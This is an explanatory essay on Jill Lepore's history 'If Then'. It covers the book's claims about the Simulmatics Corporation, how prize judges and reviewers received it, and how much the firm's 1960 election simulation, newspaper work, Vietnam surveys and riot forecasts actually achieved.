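# Jill Lepore's If Then: its reception and the dispute over Simulmatics

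## What does If Then claim about the Simulmatics Corporation?

Jill Lepore's *If Then* (2020) is a history of the Simulmatics Corporation, an American firm that from 1959 to 1970 sold computer-based estimates of how people would vote, buy or rebel. Lepore is a professor of American history at Harvard and a staff writer at The New Yorker. Liveright published the book on 15 September 2020 with the subtitle *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*. Hachette Australia's page for the John Murray edition gives the subtitle as *How One Data Company Invented the Future*. The book was on the longlist for the National Book Award. Lepore presents the firm, which almost nobody remembered, as a forerunner of Facebook, Google and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. She describes this relation in several ways, which differ in how close they make it.

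### How Lepore came to the story

The project began in 2015, when The New Yorker asked Lepore to assess the state of the polling industry. She wrote *Politics and the New Machine* (2015) and gave a version of it as a lecture at Harvard's Kennedy School. She explained what came next in Fresh Air's *A Widow Discovers That Her Marriage Wasn't 'Monogamy'* (2020), a radio episode named after its other segment. Polling had come to seem obsolete to her, because a campaign that can collect data about voters doesn't need to phone them with a hundred questions. She wanted to know when data science had started to replace polling, and her search led her to Simulmatics and the 1960 election.

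Most of the company's records were in its New York headquarters, and Lepore thinks somebody threw them out after the bankruptcy. But several of its scientists were academics who left their papers to their universities. In Data & Society's *We Don't Want the Program* (2020), a public conversation with the technology researcher danah boyd two days after the book's publication, Lepore says she came across the story when she opened an archival box at the MIT Library. Ithiel de Sola Pool, the political scientist who chaired the firm's research board, worked at MIT. She pieced the rest together from other collections and interviews, including some with the founders' children and with Vietnamese interpreters who had worked for the firm.

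This material covers the people in more detail than the software. Lepore found about 10,000 punch cards from the election research and tried to run the program again with help from the Computer History Museum, but they could not get the cards to work.

### The firm, 1959 to 1970

Edward Greenfield, a Madison Avenue advertising man and committed Democrat, founded Simulmatics, whose name combines "simulation" and "automation". On election night in 1952 he had watched CBS use a UNIVAC computer to forecast the result, and he concluded that his party needed its own computer. He turned for a method to William McPhee, a Columbia researcher whose doctoral dissertation contained a mathematical model of voting. McPhee did much of that work while he was a patient at Bellevue, the New York psychiatric hospital. Pool brought academic standing and, later, contacts in the Defense Department.

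Eugene Burdick, a Berkeley political scientist, had worked for Greenfield on Adlai Stevenson's 1956 presidential campaign. He turned down an invitation to join the new firm and wrote a novel attacking it, *The 480* (1964). Simulmatics sorted opinion-survey respondents into 480 voter types, such as lower-income rural Protestant women in the Midwest, and the title refers to these types. The company built its model of the electorate, nicknamed the People Machine, from them.

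Simulmatics' first client was the Democratic National Committee. The firm then wrote three reports for John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign, according to an NPR review that GPB carries, and took credit for his narrow win. In January 1961 Harper's Magazine ran an article on the People Machine by Thomas Morgan, who did not tell readers that he was Greenfield's close friend and had edited the reports. The company sold shares to the public that year and found customers such as Colgate-Palmolive and Ralston Purina.

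The New York Times hired Simulmatics to help cover the 1962 midterm elections, a job that ended acrimoniously, as Geoff Shullenberger recounts in The New Atlantis' *Put Not Thy Trust in Nate Silver*. By the mid-1960s the firm was struggling and turned to the Defense Department, opening an office in Saigon in 1965 to study opinion among South Vietnamese villagers. Lepore told Fresh Air that the department fired the firm in 1968, but The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction* gives the year as 1967. Simulmatics also tried to forecast riots in Rochester, New York. It was bankrupt by August 1970, according to Digital Trends' *The birth of big data*.

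### Why Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy funded by the American billionaire Robert Mercer. It obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users without proper consent and used it to target advertising for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Lepore also lists the "Leave" side in Britain's Brexit referendum among its clients. The affair became an international scandal in 2018, and through it many people first heard of a company profiling voters from their online behaviour.

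*If Then* came out seven weeks before the 2020 presidential election, in which Trump was again a candidate. The heads of Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple had appeared before Congress that summer. On Fresh Air, Lepore mentioned a New Yorker report from a few days earlier about a Trump campaign app that used the contact lists on its users' phones. It was easy to draw a parallel between the 2020 and 1960 elections. NPR's reviewer opened by describing a party in disarray, an obscure data company and a very close election before revealing that the year was 1960.

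### Three claims in one thesis

Lepore calls Simulmatics "Cold War America's Cambridge Analytica" and "the missing link in the history of technology", phrases that the historian Michael J. Kramer quotes in *History Does Not Compute*. She argues that what Greenfield's team set out to build was "not, at an elementary level, different" from what Cambridge Analytica sold. Kramer reads her argument as a revision of the prevailing account of Silicon Valley's origins. That account follows the historian Fred Turner in tracing Silicon Valley's culture to the hippies and communes of the 1960s, whereas Lepore traces it to Cold War liberals with government contracts.

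Her phrases contain at least three claims, and they need very different amounts of proof.

One claim, the influence claim, is that Simulmatics changed events in the 1960s, above all the 1960 election. To establish it, a historian would have to show that a client had the firm's advice before making a decision, that the client would otherwise have decided differently, and that the decision changed votes. A match between advice and action is only part of that proof. In an NPR interview carried by Interlochen Public Radio, Lepore says that Kennedy did everything Simulmatics suggested, including taking a stronger stand on civil rights and speaking openly about his Catholicism. She adds that there is no way to establish whether he would have done those things anyway.

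The precursor claim is far easier to support. It requires only that Simulmatics attempted early, even unsuccessfully, what later companies did, whether or not they had heard of it. Dated documents (the proposals, the voter types and the client list) are enough to show this when compared with the services of a later firm. The day after the book appeared, Nature published Lepore's essay for scientists, *Scientists Use Big Data to Sway Elections and Predict Riots* (2020), subtitled "Welcome to the 1960s". That title makes only the precursor claim. But calling the firm "the" missing link would also require checking who else was doing the same work at the time, and Lepore mentions copycat companies by about 1962.

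Another claim is that later companies and methods descend from Simulmatics through people, ideas or techniques. Lepore's Harvard page for the book implies this when it describes the Simulmatics scientists as the "long-dead grandfathers of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk". Evidence of descent would be a record of transmission, such as an employee who carried the method to another firm or a paper that later engineers read and used. Resemblance is not enough, because two groups can draw on the same sources, and the polls, election returns and behavioural science that Greenfield relied on were also available to others.

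Lepore's account of the firm's end makes such a chain harder to find. She told Fresh Air that Simulmatics "completely vanished", that she had never heard of it, and that there was hardly any scholarship on it. A forgotten firm can still have influence, and Kramer points to one possible route in the book, through Stewart Brand, the counterculture editor turned technology writer, who by the 1980s admired Pool's work on communications.

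On page 5, in a passage she read aloud on NPR, Lepore shifts from one claim about Simulmatics to another within three sentences. She first writes that the company's "legacy endures in predictive analytics, what-if simulation and behavioral data science", the last of which uses large data sets and computation to predict or influence what people do. She then writes that it "lurks behind the screen of every device", which could describe a precursor that came earlier as well as an ancestor that shaped later work. Finally, she writes that Simulmatics, "notwithstanding its own failure, helped invent" the data-mad present. A reader who has agreed that somebody tried this in 1960 ends up agreeing, without further evidence, that the attempt helped cause what came later.

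The abstract on Lepore's page for *IF THEN* (2020) also makes the influence claim, stating that the firm "manipulated consumers, destabilized politics, and disordered knowledge" decades before Facebook. She is more guarded in a passage that several reviewers quote, where she writes that by the early twenty-first century the mission of Simulmatics had "become the mission ...". This is a weaker claim because companies can share a mission without having inherited it.

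### What Lepore concedes

Lepore's own account supports most of the argument that Simulmatics achieved little. "Data was scarce. Models were weak. Computers were slow," she writes of its failure. Much of what it told Kennedy was, in her words, "fairly commonplace political wisdom among his close circle of advisers". When Fresh Air's interviewer asked how close the firm had come to being able to do what it promised, she said it was difficult to tell.

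Lepore is just as hard on Cambridge Analytica. In the book's last pages she connects the two companies, then dismisses the later one as "the same hucksterism" and its claims of effectiveness as "the same flimflam". She told Fresh Air that Cambridge Analytica would like people to think it had a huge effect, and that the effect is hard to measure even now. Given her view of Cambridge Analytica, the two firms were most alike in how they sold themselves. That makes the phrase "Cold War America's Cambridge Analytica", used in the 2020 publicity, closer to an insult than to the warning about a powerful machine that readers probably took it for.

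Lepore's remark to boyd that "everything the company did badly has since been done well" is hard to reconcile with that. She may have been thinking of the large platforms' advertising business rather than campaign consultants. But Simulmatics began with election work, and if the best-known modern campaign consultancy sold flimflam, "everything" is too strong.

### The argument against prediction

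Much of Lepore's objection to Simulmatics does not depend on whether the People Machine worked. She accepts prediction in astronomy, medicine and climate research, but argues that human nature does not obey laws the way falling bodies do, and she calls the belief that it does a new religion. She says that predicting behaviour for profit has caused havoc in fields including politics, advertising and journalism, and that its rise marked "the near abandonment of humanistic knowledge".

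In her conversation with boyd, Lepore says Simulmatics mostly tried to predict the behavior of three groups: Black voters, housewives and Vietnamese peasants. In 1960, when anyone could watch the Greensboro lunch-counter sit-ins on television, the firm's white, liberal scientists instead wrote a FORTRAN program to learn about Black voters. Lepore offers Burdick as a counterexample because he had seen by 1964 what this sort of work could do to American politics, and she credits his training as a political theorist.

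Lepore takes from him the argument that when a campaign sorts the population into types and writes a separate message for each, voters hear only what suits their type and never a proposal addressed to everyone. They then vote as members of that type instead of asking, as representative government needs them to, who would best serve the common good. On this view, better software would only make the sorting more efficient. When boyd passed on a question from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, about how industry could build systems that support democracy, Lepore answered that the question assumed more code would fix the problem, and said, "We don't want the program."

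Newton Minow, an adviser to Stevenson, wrote in 1959 that Greenfield's proposal could not work, was immoral and ought to be illegal. The objection that it could not work is weaker than the moral one. Forecasting doesn't require a law like that of gravity, only regularities that allow better predictions than guessing, and if others have since forecast well, such regularities exist.

Burdick's objection holds whether or not the predictions are accurate, because the harm he feared comes from sorting voters and sending each group separate messages. The firm's first project is a difficult case for this objection. Lepore told boyd that George Gallup did not poll Black voters. Greenfield sorted the electorate by race to show the Democrats that those voters mattered.

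Pool answered the critics by arguing that candidates should have as much information as possible, and that the contest would be fair once the other side had its own People Machine. Lepore thinks this argument won. "How we got to this place is because no one said no to Simulmatics," she told Fresh Air. By her own account, Minow and Burdick did say no, so she presumably means that nobody with the power to stop the firm did. That is a claim about missing rules, and a reader could accept it without believing that any technique passed from Simulmatics to Facebook.

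Lepore continued the subject in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (August 2026). The "artificial state" is her name for government by corporate-owned machines without the consent of the governed. The book traces the political use of mechanised data from the late 1950s onwards, according to Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'*. Yet in Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she dates the present era from the start of the twenty-first century and attributes it to Silicon Valley's libertarianism. Greenfield and his colleagues were liberals who wanted the federal government as a customer, which makes them an unlikely source for a movement that wanted no laws in cyberspace.

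## How did prize judges, reviewers and historians receive the book?

### The prizes

Two days after *If Then* came out, the National Book Foundation put it on the longlist for its nonfiction award. The Associated Press (2020) reported the ten titles on 17 September. According to Publishers Weekly (2020), publishers had submitted 609 nonfiction books that year to a panel of five judges chaired by the writer Terry Tempest Williams. Kirkus Reviews pointed out in *National Book Awards Nonfiction Longlist Unveiled* that Lepore was the only author on the list with an earlier nomination for the award.

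The book did not advance to the five nonfiction finalists announced on 6 October, according to Publishers Weekly's *2020 NBA Finalists Announced* (2020). The prize went to *The Dead Are Arising*, a life of Malcolm X by Les Payne and Tamara Payne, which Liveright had also published.

*If Then* was also one of six titles on the 2020 shortlist for the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award, according to Five Books' *Books by Jill Lepore*. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle chose it as one of her five best economics books of the year. She told Five Books that some current hopes of using AI to understand society are just like those of the 1960s, "except with faster computers, and more data". She also took a lesson from the book, to be cautious about forecasts, which depends only on the claim that Simulmatics was a precursor of today's efforts.

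A National Book Award longlisting is evidence of the qualities the judges look for. The National Book Foundation's *Mission & History* says the foundation's mission is to celebrate "the best literature published in the United States" and that the awards made their name by recognising literary excellence. In the foundation's *Submissions Open for the 2026 National Book Awards* (2026), its director says the longlists will include books that "educate, entertain, and inspire". Neither statement requires judges to test a book's historical argument.

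The novelist Rebecca Makkai, who judged the National Book Award for fiction in 2020 and has served on several other panels, describes how judging works in *Book Prizes Don't Work How You Think*. Most panels, she says, are simply told to pick the best book of the year, and they decide among themselves what "best" means. The organisation checks only that a book is eligible. Judges usually divide up the first round of reading, so one person's taste can decide whether a book gets a second reader. If five judges split 609 books evenly, each would get about 120.

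Makkai was not on the nonfiction panel, which may have worked differently. But a judge with 120 books to get through in a few months is not going to check Lepore's footnotes against the Pool papers at MIT. The longlisting shows that a few experienced readers thought *If Then* one of the best books of the year. Neither the longlisting nor the judges' later decision not to make it a finalist is evidence of whether Facebook descends from Simulmatics.

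### The press

Trade magazines, which review books early for librarians and booksellers, disagreed about *If Then* months before it was published. Kirkus gave it a starred review, dated 26 April 2020 and reprinted by Barnes & Noble. The reviewer thought Lepore "convincingly demonstrates" that Simulmatics's work paved the way for Facebook. As an example of the firm's achievements, the reviewer said it "claimed credit" for Kennedy's election, but claiming credit is publicity and doesn't show that the firm helped elect him.

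About two weeks later, Publishers Weekly's reviewer called the book "colorful yet disjointed" and only "sporadically entertaining", and complained that Lepore doesn't fully distinguish between the firm's hype and what it accomplished. The complaint is a little unfair, because Lepore calls the models weak and the advice commonplace in some passages, but it does apply to the sentences that frame the book, in which the failed firm nonetheless "helped invent" the present. Several later reviewers raised the same problem at greater length.

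Booklist also gave the book a starred review. BookBrowse credits the magazine with calling it "a perceptive work of historically informed dissent", and the Booklist reviewer doubted that the data companies would take any warning from it. In Library Journal, Thomas Karel, a college librarian, recommended the book to scholars for its research and to general readers for its "novelistic scope". Karel's summary gives the firm's legacy as the internet, social networks and companies like Cambridge Analytica, which is a bolder claim than Lepore's own list on page 5, where she leaves out the internet.

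The most prominent favourable notice was "Simulating Democracy", an essay in the New York Review of Books by the science writer James Gleick. The blog (Roughly) Daily reprinted its opening in *What might once have been called advertising*. Gleick calls Lepore "brilliant and prolific" and finds the book deeply researched and elegantly written. He also acknowledges that the company was small, describing it as a "bit player" that stumbled through the decade. He quotes Irving Kristol, later a founder of neoconservatism, who dismissed it in 1964 as a struggling little company, and writes that Kristol "wasn't wrong". Gleick thinks Lepore has found a "plausible untold origin story" for present-day surveillance, but calling the story plausible does not mean that anyone has traced how the company's work led to that surveillance.

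Lauren LeBlanc wrote in The Observer, as quoted by Barnes & Noble, that Lepore "skillfully argues" that the Simulmatics men's use of technology "brought us to this current political climate". Shelf Awareness called the book "both illuminating and cautionary". NPR's reviewer enjoyed it but found a "dissonance" at its centre, because Lepore never settles whether the firm was effective and sinister or ineffective and duplicitous. The reviewer thought most of the evidence suggested it was ineffective and duplicitous.

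A reviewer's opinion of the storytelling did not reliably predict their opinion of the argument. J.C. Pan, in The New Republic, praised Lepore's "exceptional skill as storyteller" but concluded that Simulmatics was unremarkable in many ways, with a legacy in the political norms it "inadvertently foreshadowed". Joshua Krook's *Creating a People Machine*, in Australian Book Review, judged the book badly organised but accepted the comparison with Cambridge Analytica without reservation. Krook thought both companies had realised that targeted messages could manipulate people. Lepore herself says nobody has shown that they have this power, and she calls Cambridge Analytica's claims of effectiveness flimflam.

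The publicity makes the reception look warmer than it was. In his 2020 New York Times review, *Before Google and Facebook*, Seth Mnookin called the book "fascinating but flawed". The publisher's description on Bookreporter quotes the New York Times Book Review as calling the book "exhilarating". In the longer excerpt on the review site Book Marks, that word describes Lepore's writing "when she's at her best", and the next sentence, which begins "Here, however", turns to the book's faults.

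### Chronology, digressions and the cast

Publishers Weekly called the chronology confusing, and Mnookin complained that Lepore tells events out of order. Pan notes in The New Republic that the corporation doesn't really appear until about 100 pages into the 432-page book, after Lepore has introduced the people who would run it.

Krook objects to the general history. He writes that as soon as the company's story gets going, the book "back-pedals" into decades of American politics, and he had to get through long stretches that barely mention Simulmatics. He thinks Lepore should have chosen between a history of the country and a history of the firm, and that "in the end, the book does neither well". He wonders whether she lacked the documents for a history of the company alone. That is a reasonable guess, since few of the company's own records survive, and a historian working from personal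 papers will know more about marriages and friendships than about invoices. But a lack of company records doesn't mean she had to fill the space with general history such as the Cuban missile crisis.

NPR's reviewer counted the same material as a strength, and listed the missile crisis, the split among Democrats over civil rights, the campus protests and the assassinations as the "larger context" that Lepore works into the story. Whether this material helps the book is partly a matter of taste, but the story needs some of it. The Saigon office makes sense only if a reader knows why the Pentagon wanted surveys of Vietnamese villagers. The method also creates a problem for the argument, because readers who see a small company on page after page beside the great events of its decade can easily suppose that it had something to do with them.

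The book's large cast may have confused even professional readers. Burdick, the novelist who attacked the firm, had turned down Greenfield's invitation to join it. But Krook puts him first in the "Simulmatics line-up", and the Kirkus reviewer refers to "the other principals" after discussing Burdick, as if he had been one. Reviewers work fast, so these slips don't prove that the book is badly built, but it does give Burdick a great deal of space for a man who was never on the staff.

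Michael Kramer offers the fullest defence of Lepore's method. His example is the opening scene, in which the company's scientists work under a geodesic dome on a Long Island beach in the summer of 1961. Lepore gives a sentence or two to the chalk and computer printouts and a long paragraph to the wives and the seventeen children. The women make potato salad and swap copies of *Peyton Place*, and the sunburned children, doused in vinegar by their mothers, smell of pickles. Kramer admits that this looks like mere colour, but he argues that it restates the book's thesis in another form. Lepore's complaint against the People Machine is that data always distorts life as people live it, and no punch card could hold any of these details.

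This reading is attractive, but it would justify almost any detail of a family holiday, since punch cards could record none of them. It also doesn't explain the order of events. Pan gives a better reason for the gossip. The men of Simulmatics spent their summers together, and those in the firm's Cambridge office lived down the street from the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. and the politician Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Moynihan later became a consultant to the firm and brought it the job in Rochester, and Pool's relationship with Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, helped it win the Vietnam contract. The product was weak, so a history of the company has to explain why anybody bought it. Friendship is a large part of the answer, and on this reading the domestic chapters are evidence of it.

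### The research and the women

Even unfriendly reviewers mostly did not criticize the archival work, and many admired it. The New York Journal of Books reviewer wrote that Lepore "must be the envy of many historians". NPR's reviewer thought the characters seem so alive because of the family papers and the interviews with the people closest to them.

Lepore also used papers and interviews to include people whom a company history might have left out. She interviewed Maureen Shea, a young employee whom Simulmatics sent to its Saigon office in the summer of 1966, during the buildup of American ground troops, and drew on her letters. The media historian Will Mari (2021), reviewing the book in the journal Technology and Culture, calls the result "riveting, almost exquisite, in its detail". He also thinks the scientists' painful family lives help explain what came of pursuing quantitative research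 "at the expense of all else". Gleick, in the excerpt on Book Marks, likewise notices the "often miserable wives". Darius Kazemi, in *Lots of potential but less than the sum of its parts*, gave the book two stars out of five, but he said the best thing about it was that Lepore refuses to erase the women, employees as well as wives.

The research earned wide respect, but much of it is about how Greenfield's circle lived, what they believed and how they treated their families. Letters from Saigon, for example, cannot show whether an engineer at Google ever used anything the firm made.

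### Historians

Mari's review appeared in June 2021, nine months after the book. He credits Lepore with being the first to treat the origins of Simulmatics "holistically, even exhaustively", and calls the book a needed "deep dive". He also points to an earlier scholarly account, Charlton McIlwain's *Black Software* (2019), which covers the racial side of the firm's work, including its attempts to forecast unrest for the government. Lepore was therefore about right when she said on Fresh Air that there was hardly any scholarship on the firm, though the publicity might lead readers to think there was none.

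Mari is more generous than many of the journalists about the larger claims. He states as fact that the company "helped JFK get elected", which Lepore says there is no way to establish. He calls it the "sad, forgotten grandfather" of Facebook, Google and Cambridge Analytica, but adds that it "would be a stretch" to make Simulmatics alone the source of present troubles with misinformation. That caveat rules out only a sole cause, so it does not reject Lepore's ancestry claim, which was that the firm "helped invent" the present. Mari most regrets a missed chance to regulate the industry before it grew, which is close to Lepore's complaint that nobody stopped the firm.

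Kramer, writing for the Society for US Intellectual History, calls the book "intellectual history at its finest" and says Lepore cares more about the ideas behind the company than the company itself. A historian who reads it that way can admire it without much minding that the People Machine worked poorly. Kramer also mentions that Lepore has had a mixed reception among academics. Richard White, a historian of the nineteenth century, criticised her survey *These Truths* in 2019, and Kramer suspects that hostility to her stems partly from her writing style and perhaps from jealousy or misogyny. That could explain the harsh tone of some reviews, but the doubts about *If Then* came largely from newspapers and magazines and concerned evidence.

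*SimPolitics* (Fenwick McKelvey, 2026), a longer academic history of the subject, has since traced American attempts to model voters, and then whole world systems, on computers. McKelvey, who teaches communication studies at Concordia University in Montreal, says he wanted to bring some humility to the field's "grand claims". The magazine Rorotoko, introducing his account of the book, says the lesson is that computers changed American politics through databases and direct mail, "not grand simulations".

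## How much did Simulmatics influence elections, news and war?

Simulmatics did its best work first, in its simulation of the 1960 election. This is also the easiest of its projects to check, because Pool and the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson described the method in *The Simulmatics Project* (1961), an article in Public Opinion Quarterly. They and a younger colleague, Samuel Popkin, expanded the article into a book, *Candidates, Issues, and Strategies* (1964). In an interview excerpted by Bunk, a website on American history, Lepore explains that the firm began with voting because "democracy generates its own data," and census figures, polls and election returns already existed in bulk.

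### How the 1960 simulation worked

Pool's team combined the answers of more than 100,000 people from old polls, mostly by Gallup and Roper. They sorted the people into the 480 voter types and the pollsters' questions into 52 issue clusters, on subjects such as foreign aid and the United Nations. For each voter type and cluster, the computer stored how many people had answered and what percentage were for, against or undecided, making a table of 24,960 cells. With 100,000 people, the average is about 208 per type, and since no single poll asked about everything, many cells must have been based on far fewer.

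Pooling polls from different years makes sense only if the gaps between voter types stay fairly steady as overall opinion shifts. *Election Simulation* (1965), an article in a European sociology journal, mentions tests that gave "some suggestion" that the gaps did stay steady.

The table contained attitudes, not predictions, so the researchers had to write a rule for how each type of voter would react to an issue. For Kennedy's Catholicism, they assumed that Protestant Republicans would vote much as they had in 1956. They also assumed that Protestant Democrats would desert him in proportion to how many people of their type had told pollsters they would not vote for a Catholic, and that some Catholics who usually voted Republican would switch to him. The computer did the arithmetic, but the researchers made the political judgements when they wrote these rules.

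The last step was to estimate what share of each state's voters belonged to each type, then average the types' votes, weighted by those shares. The following illustration uses invented numbers and three voter types instead of 480.

| Voter type | Democratic vote, religion ignored | Democratic vote, religion counted | Share of State A | Share of State B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant Democrats | 80% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
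| Protestant Republicans | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Catholics | 55% | 75% | 20% | 40% |

In State A, ignoring religion gives the Democrat 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 55, or 54 per cent. Counting it gives him 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 75, or 48 per cent, so he loses. In State B, counting religion by the same rules raises his share from 49 to 51 per cent, so he wins. Voters of each type behave the same way in both states, so the results differ only because the mix of voter types is different.

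### How accurate it was

Pool and Abelson reported a correlation of 0.82 between the simulated and the actual Kennedy vote across 32 northern states. Squaring that gives 0.67, so the simulation accounted for about two-thirds of the variation among those states. This was good work for 1960, and it used no polls from after October 1958, nearly two years before the Democrats nominated Kennedy.

A correlation measures the pattern across states and ignores the overall level. If the simulation had given Kennedy ten points too few in every state, the correlation would still have been 0.82, but the forecast would have shown him losing badly. The 0.82 figure also leaves out the South. *Election Simulation* adds that the rule for Protestant Republicans had a built-in tilt towards Nixon, because 1956 was the year of Eisenhower's landslide. Weighting each state by its electoral votes made little difference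 to the correlation or the size of the errors, though the source for that was a letter from Pool.

The 0.82 figure also doesn't show that anybody needed the computer. A clerk with each state's past vote and its proportion of Catholics might have come close, and a fair test would compare the clerk's estimates with the computer's. The broad pattern was publicly known. TIME's *Thin Slices* printed Gallup figures comparing Nixon's support in 1960 with Eisenhower's in 1956. The Republican share had fallen from 63 to 61 per cent among Protestants and from 49 to 27 per cent among Catholics.

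### Whether Kennedy took the advice

An accurate forecast can sit unread in a drawer, so the influence claim depends on what Kennedy's campaign did with the reports.

Robert Kennedy, who ran his brother John's campaign, wanted to know whether to play down the religious issue or confront it. The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* includes Simulmatics' answer: "The net worst has been done." The firm reasoned that most of the Protestants who would leave John Kennedy over his religion had already left. It expected an openly bitter fight to bring him Catholics and other voters who resented prejudice, so he had little to gain from keeping quiet.

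Chicago Boyz's *Summer Rerun*, a blog post about Burdick's novel, reports the prediction that confronting the issue would move eleven states with 122 electoral votes away from Kennedy and six states with 132 towards him, a net gain of ten votes. Those six states averaged 22 votes each, so a mistake about one of them could have turned the gain into a loss, and a correlation of 0.82 leaves plenty of room for such a mistake.

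The Simulmatics report can't have given John Kennedy the idea of speaking publicly about his faith. He had already given a speech on his religion to newspaper editors in April 1960, and he had faced the question again in the West Virginia primary in May. He spoke about it to Protestant ministers in Houston less than three weeks after his brother Robert received the report, which fits the claim that it influenced him. The report may have strengthened his resolve, or given one side of an argument inside the campaign some numbers to quote, but he also had a full-time pollster, Louis Harris.

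The evidence on civil rights is no better. Simulmatics advised Kennedy to take a stronger stand and he did, but Lepore concedes that much of the firm's advice was commonplace among his advisers. The New Republic notes that Kennedy won Black and Jewish voters after Simulmatics predicted that condemning anti-Catholic prejudice would appeal to them. But any Democrat could have expected to win Jewish voters, since only 25 per cent of them had backed Eisenhower even in 1956, according to Gallup figures printed in TIME.

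After the election, Kennedy's spokesman Pierre Salinger said, "We did not use the machine." *The Victory Lab*, a later book on the science of campaigning, calls that a lie, according to Chicago Boyz. It was at least misleading, since the campaign had asked for the reports and received them. But campaigns often buy advice they don't follow. Both sides also had a motive to misstate the firm's role, since an incoming president would not want to owe his office to a computer and a new company wanted customers. Irving Kristol was probably about right when he wrote in 1964 that the firm had "worked on a few problems for the Kennedy organization", a description that (Roughly) Daily reprints.

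### The Harper's article

Simulmatics became famous through an article by Thomas Morgan in Harper's. The article reached newsstands in late December 1960, a few weeks before Kennedy's inauguration, and credited his narrow victory to a secret computer. It also quoted Harold Lasswell of Yale, who called the work "the A-bomb of the social sciences" and compared it to the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. News outlets across the country picked up the story of a "robot campaign strategist". Mnookin thinks the scandal briefly threatened the legitimacy of Kennedy's presidency before it began.

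Morgan had edited the reports his article described, and within a few months he also owned part of the company and had the title of "information manager". Mnookin calls the article a "hacky publicity stunt". Dag Spicer writes in *The People Machine* (2020), an essay for the Computer History Museum, that the public reaction was almost universal condemnation and a brief public relations disaster. But the stunt worked. People who warned that the People Machine could choose a president were repeating the company's sales pitch, and The New Republic reports that the firm had a new set of corporate clients within months.

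The stunt still shapes how writers describe Morgan's article. Christine Rosen's *The long, complicated history of "people analytics"* (2020) calls it an "exposé", and so does The New Republic's reviewer, even though the reviewer knew that Morgan was Greenfield's friend. The article is very weak evidence about the election, because the people making the claim were also selling the product.

### The New York Times, 1962

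The new clients did not make the company prosperous. According to Publishers Weekly, it struggled to compete with advertising agencies that had large data sets of their own. Elections had been unusually easy to study because an archive held years of national polls. The agencies held the data on products such as shampoo and dog food, and Simulmatics had to work without it.

Simulmatics' job for the New York Times concerned voting. The firm's scientists had always rented time on university computers, but for this contract, according to Kazemi, they put a huge and expensive IBM mainframe in the paper's offices and then did not know how to use it. A post-mortem that Lepore quotes and Mnookin repeats called the collaboration "a completely disorganised shambles". Even if it had gone well, it would not have been new, because CBS had used a computer in its election-night broadcast ten years earlier.

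### Vietnam

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) became the main customer and provided 70 per cent of the firm's annual revenue, by Mnookin's account. Rosen quotes Pool as saying, "Vietnam is the greatest social-science laboratory we have ever had!" Simulmatics was meant to assess whether the campaign to win the "hearts and minds" of the Vietnamese was succeeding. Its staff interviewed civilians, soldiers and former Vietcong fighters, and drew up psychological profiles of them.

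None of the Americans in the Saigon office seemed willing or able to learn Vietnamese, according to The New Republic. They depended on local interpreters but told them almost nothing about the project's purpose, and the interviews often went off track. Some managers spent more time building lavish facilities than doing research.

Some of the problems Simulmatics faced in Vietnam would have defeated anyone. Seymour Deitchman, a Pentagon official involved in wartime social research, describes the general difficulties in *The Best-Laid Schemes*. South Vietnamese officials controlled access to particular prisoners, and some American researchers suspected that people were telling them what they wanted to hear. Those conditions make any survey doubtful, but they don't explain the allegations of "negligence, malfeasance, and even fraud" that preceded the closing of the Saigon project. ARPA criticised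 Simulmatics specifically, saying that it "appears more a sham" and brought discredit on "behavioural research in general".

Mnookin writes that Simulmatics helped direct the counterinsurgency, among other things, and then corrects himself: "Or, rather, it tried to do those things." None of the reviewers names a military decision that followed from a Simulmatics survey.

Simulmatics may have had more influence through its people than through its products. Academic studies by Pool and a few colleagues gave the Army an early blueprint for Project Camelot, a programme to predict and suppress uprisings abroad, which the Pentagon cancelled in 1965. Spicer adds that the company served in many ways as a shell that hid university academics' role in military research from public scrutiny. If so, the company was useful to those academics whether or not its surveys were any good.

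### The riot forecast

The federal government hired Simulmatics again, this time for domestic work. The Kerner Commission, which President Johnson convened in 1967 to study that year's riots, paid the firm to devise a formula that the authorities could use to predict unrest. Rosen calls the predictions dubious.

In Rochester, an early version of the method produced a forecast of violence at about 11 p.m. on Sunday 23 July. It isn't clear that a riot took place. According to The New Republic, Simulmatics insisted that one had and that the presence of police had defused it. The forecast therefore couldn't be proved wrong, because Simulmatics could credit a quiet night to its warning.

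Simulmatics could have tested its riot forecasts by making them for many nights and several cities, sealing some so that the police could not act on them, and counting the misses. The forecasts would also have needed to be more accurate than a guess. Newark had had a riot earlier that month and Detroit's began that same Sunday, so predicting trouble in another northern city did not take much insight.

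### The charge of overstatement

Mnookin bases his criticism of the book on this record. Lepore wants Simulmatics to be both a parable for the present and a precursor of it, he argues, but the firm "failed at almost everything it tried to do". The 1960 simulation was an exception, since it matched the northern vote well. Mnookin is also rather hard on the staff. He thinks Pool lacked the basic competence expected of a scientist, while Kazemi, who liked the book less, counts Pool among the few people at the firm who were good at their work. But Pool's competence wouldn't show that Simulmatics changed any more decisions.

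Mnookin then says that overstating the firm's role does not make Lepore's conclusions "any less true". That holds for some of them, such as her complaint about privacy law, which does not depend on Simulmatics. Conservative opponents of Johnson's Great Society killed a proposal for an agency to set rules for the federal government's store of personal data, and the Privacy Act of 1974 failed to protect that data from private corporations. Anyone can check this in the legislative record. Her conclusion that people now live inside a machine that "divides voters" and "undermines democracy" could also be true, but the evidence would have to come from research on today's platforms rather than from Simulmatics, which could not operate its own mainframe.

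Lepore writes that if things had gone differently in the 1960s, "this future might have been saved", a passage that Rosen quotes. This conclusion does depend on the history, because it matters what should have gone differently. Shutting down Simulmatics would have removed a company that was heading for bankruptcy anyway. A law on data ownership might have done more, and Congress had the chance to consider one. At hearings in 1966, a scientist from RAND, the think tank that did much of the Pentagon's research, told Congress to ask who owns data and whether it can be sold. Those hearings support Lepore's argument better than anything Simulmatics did.

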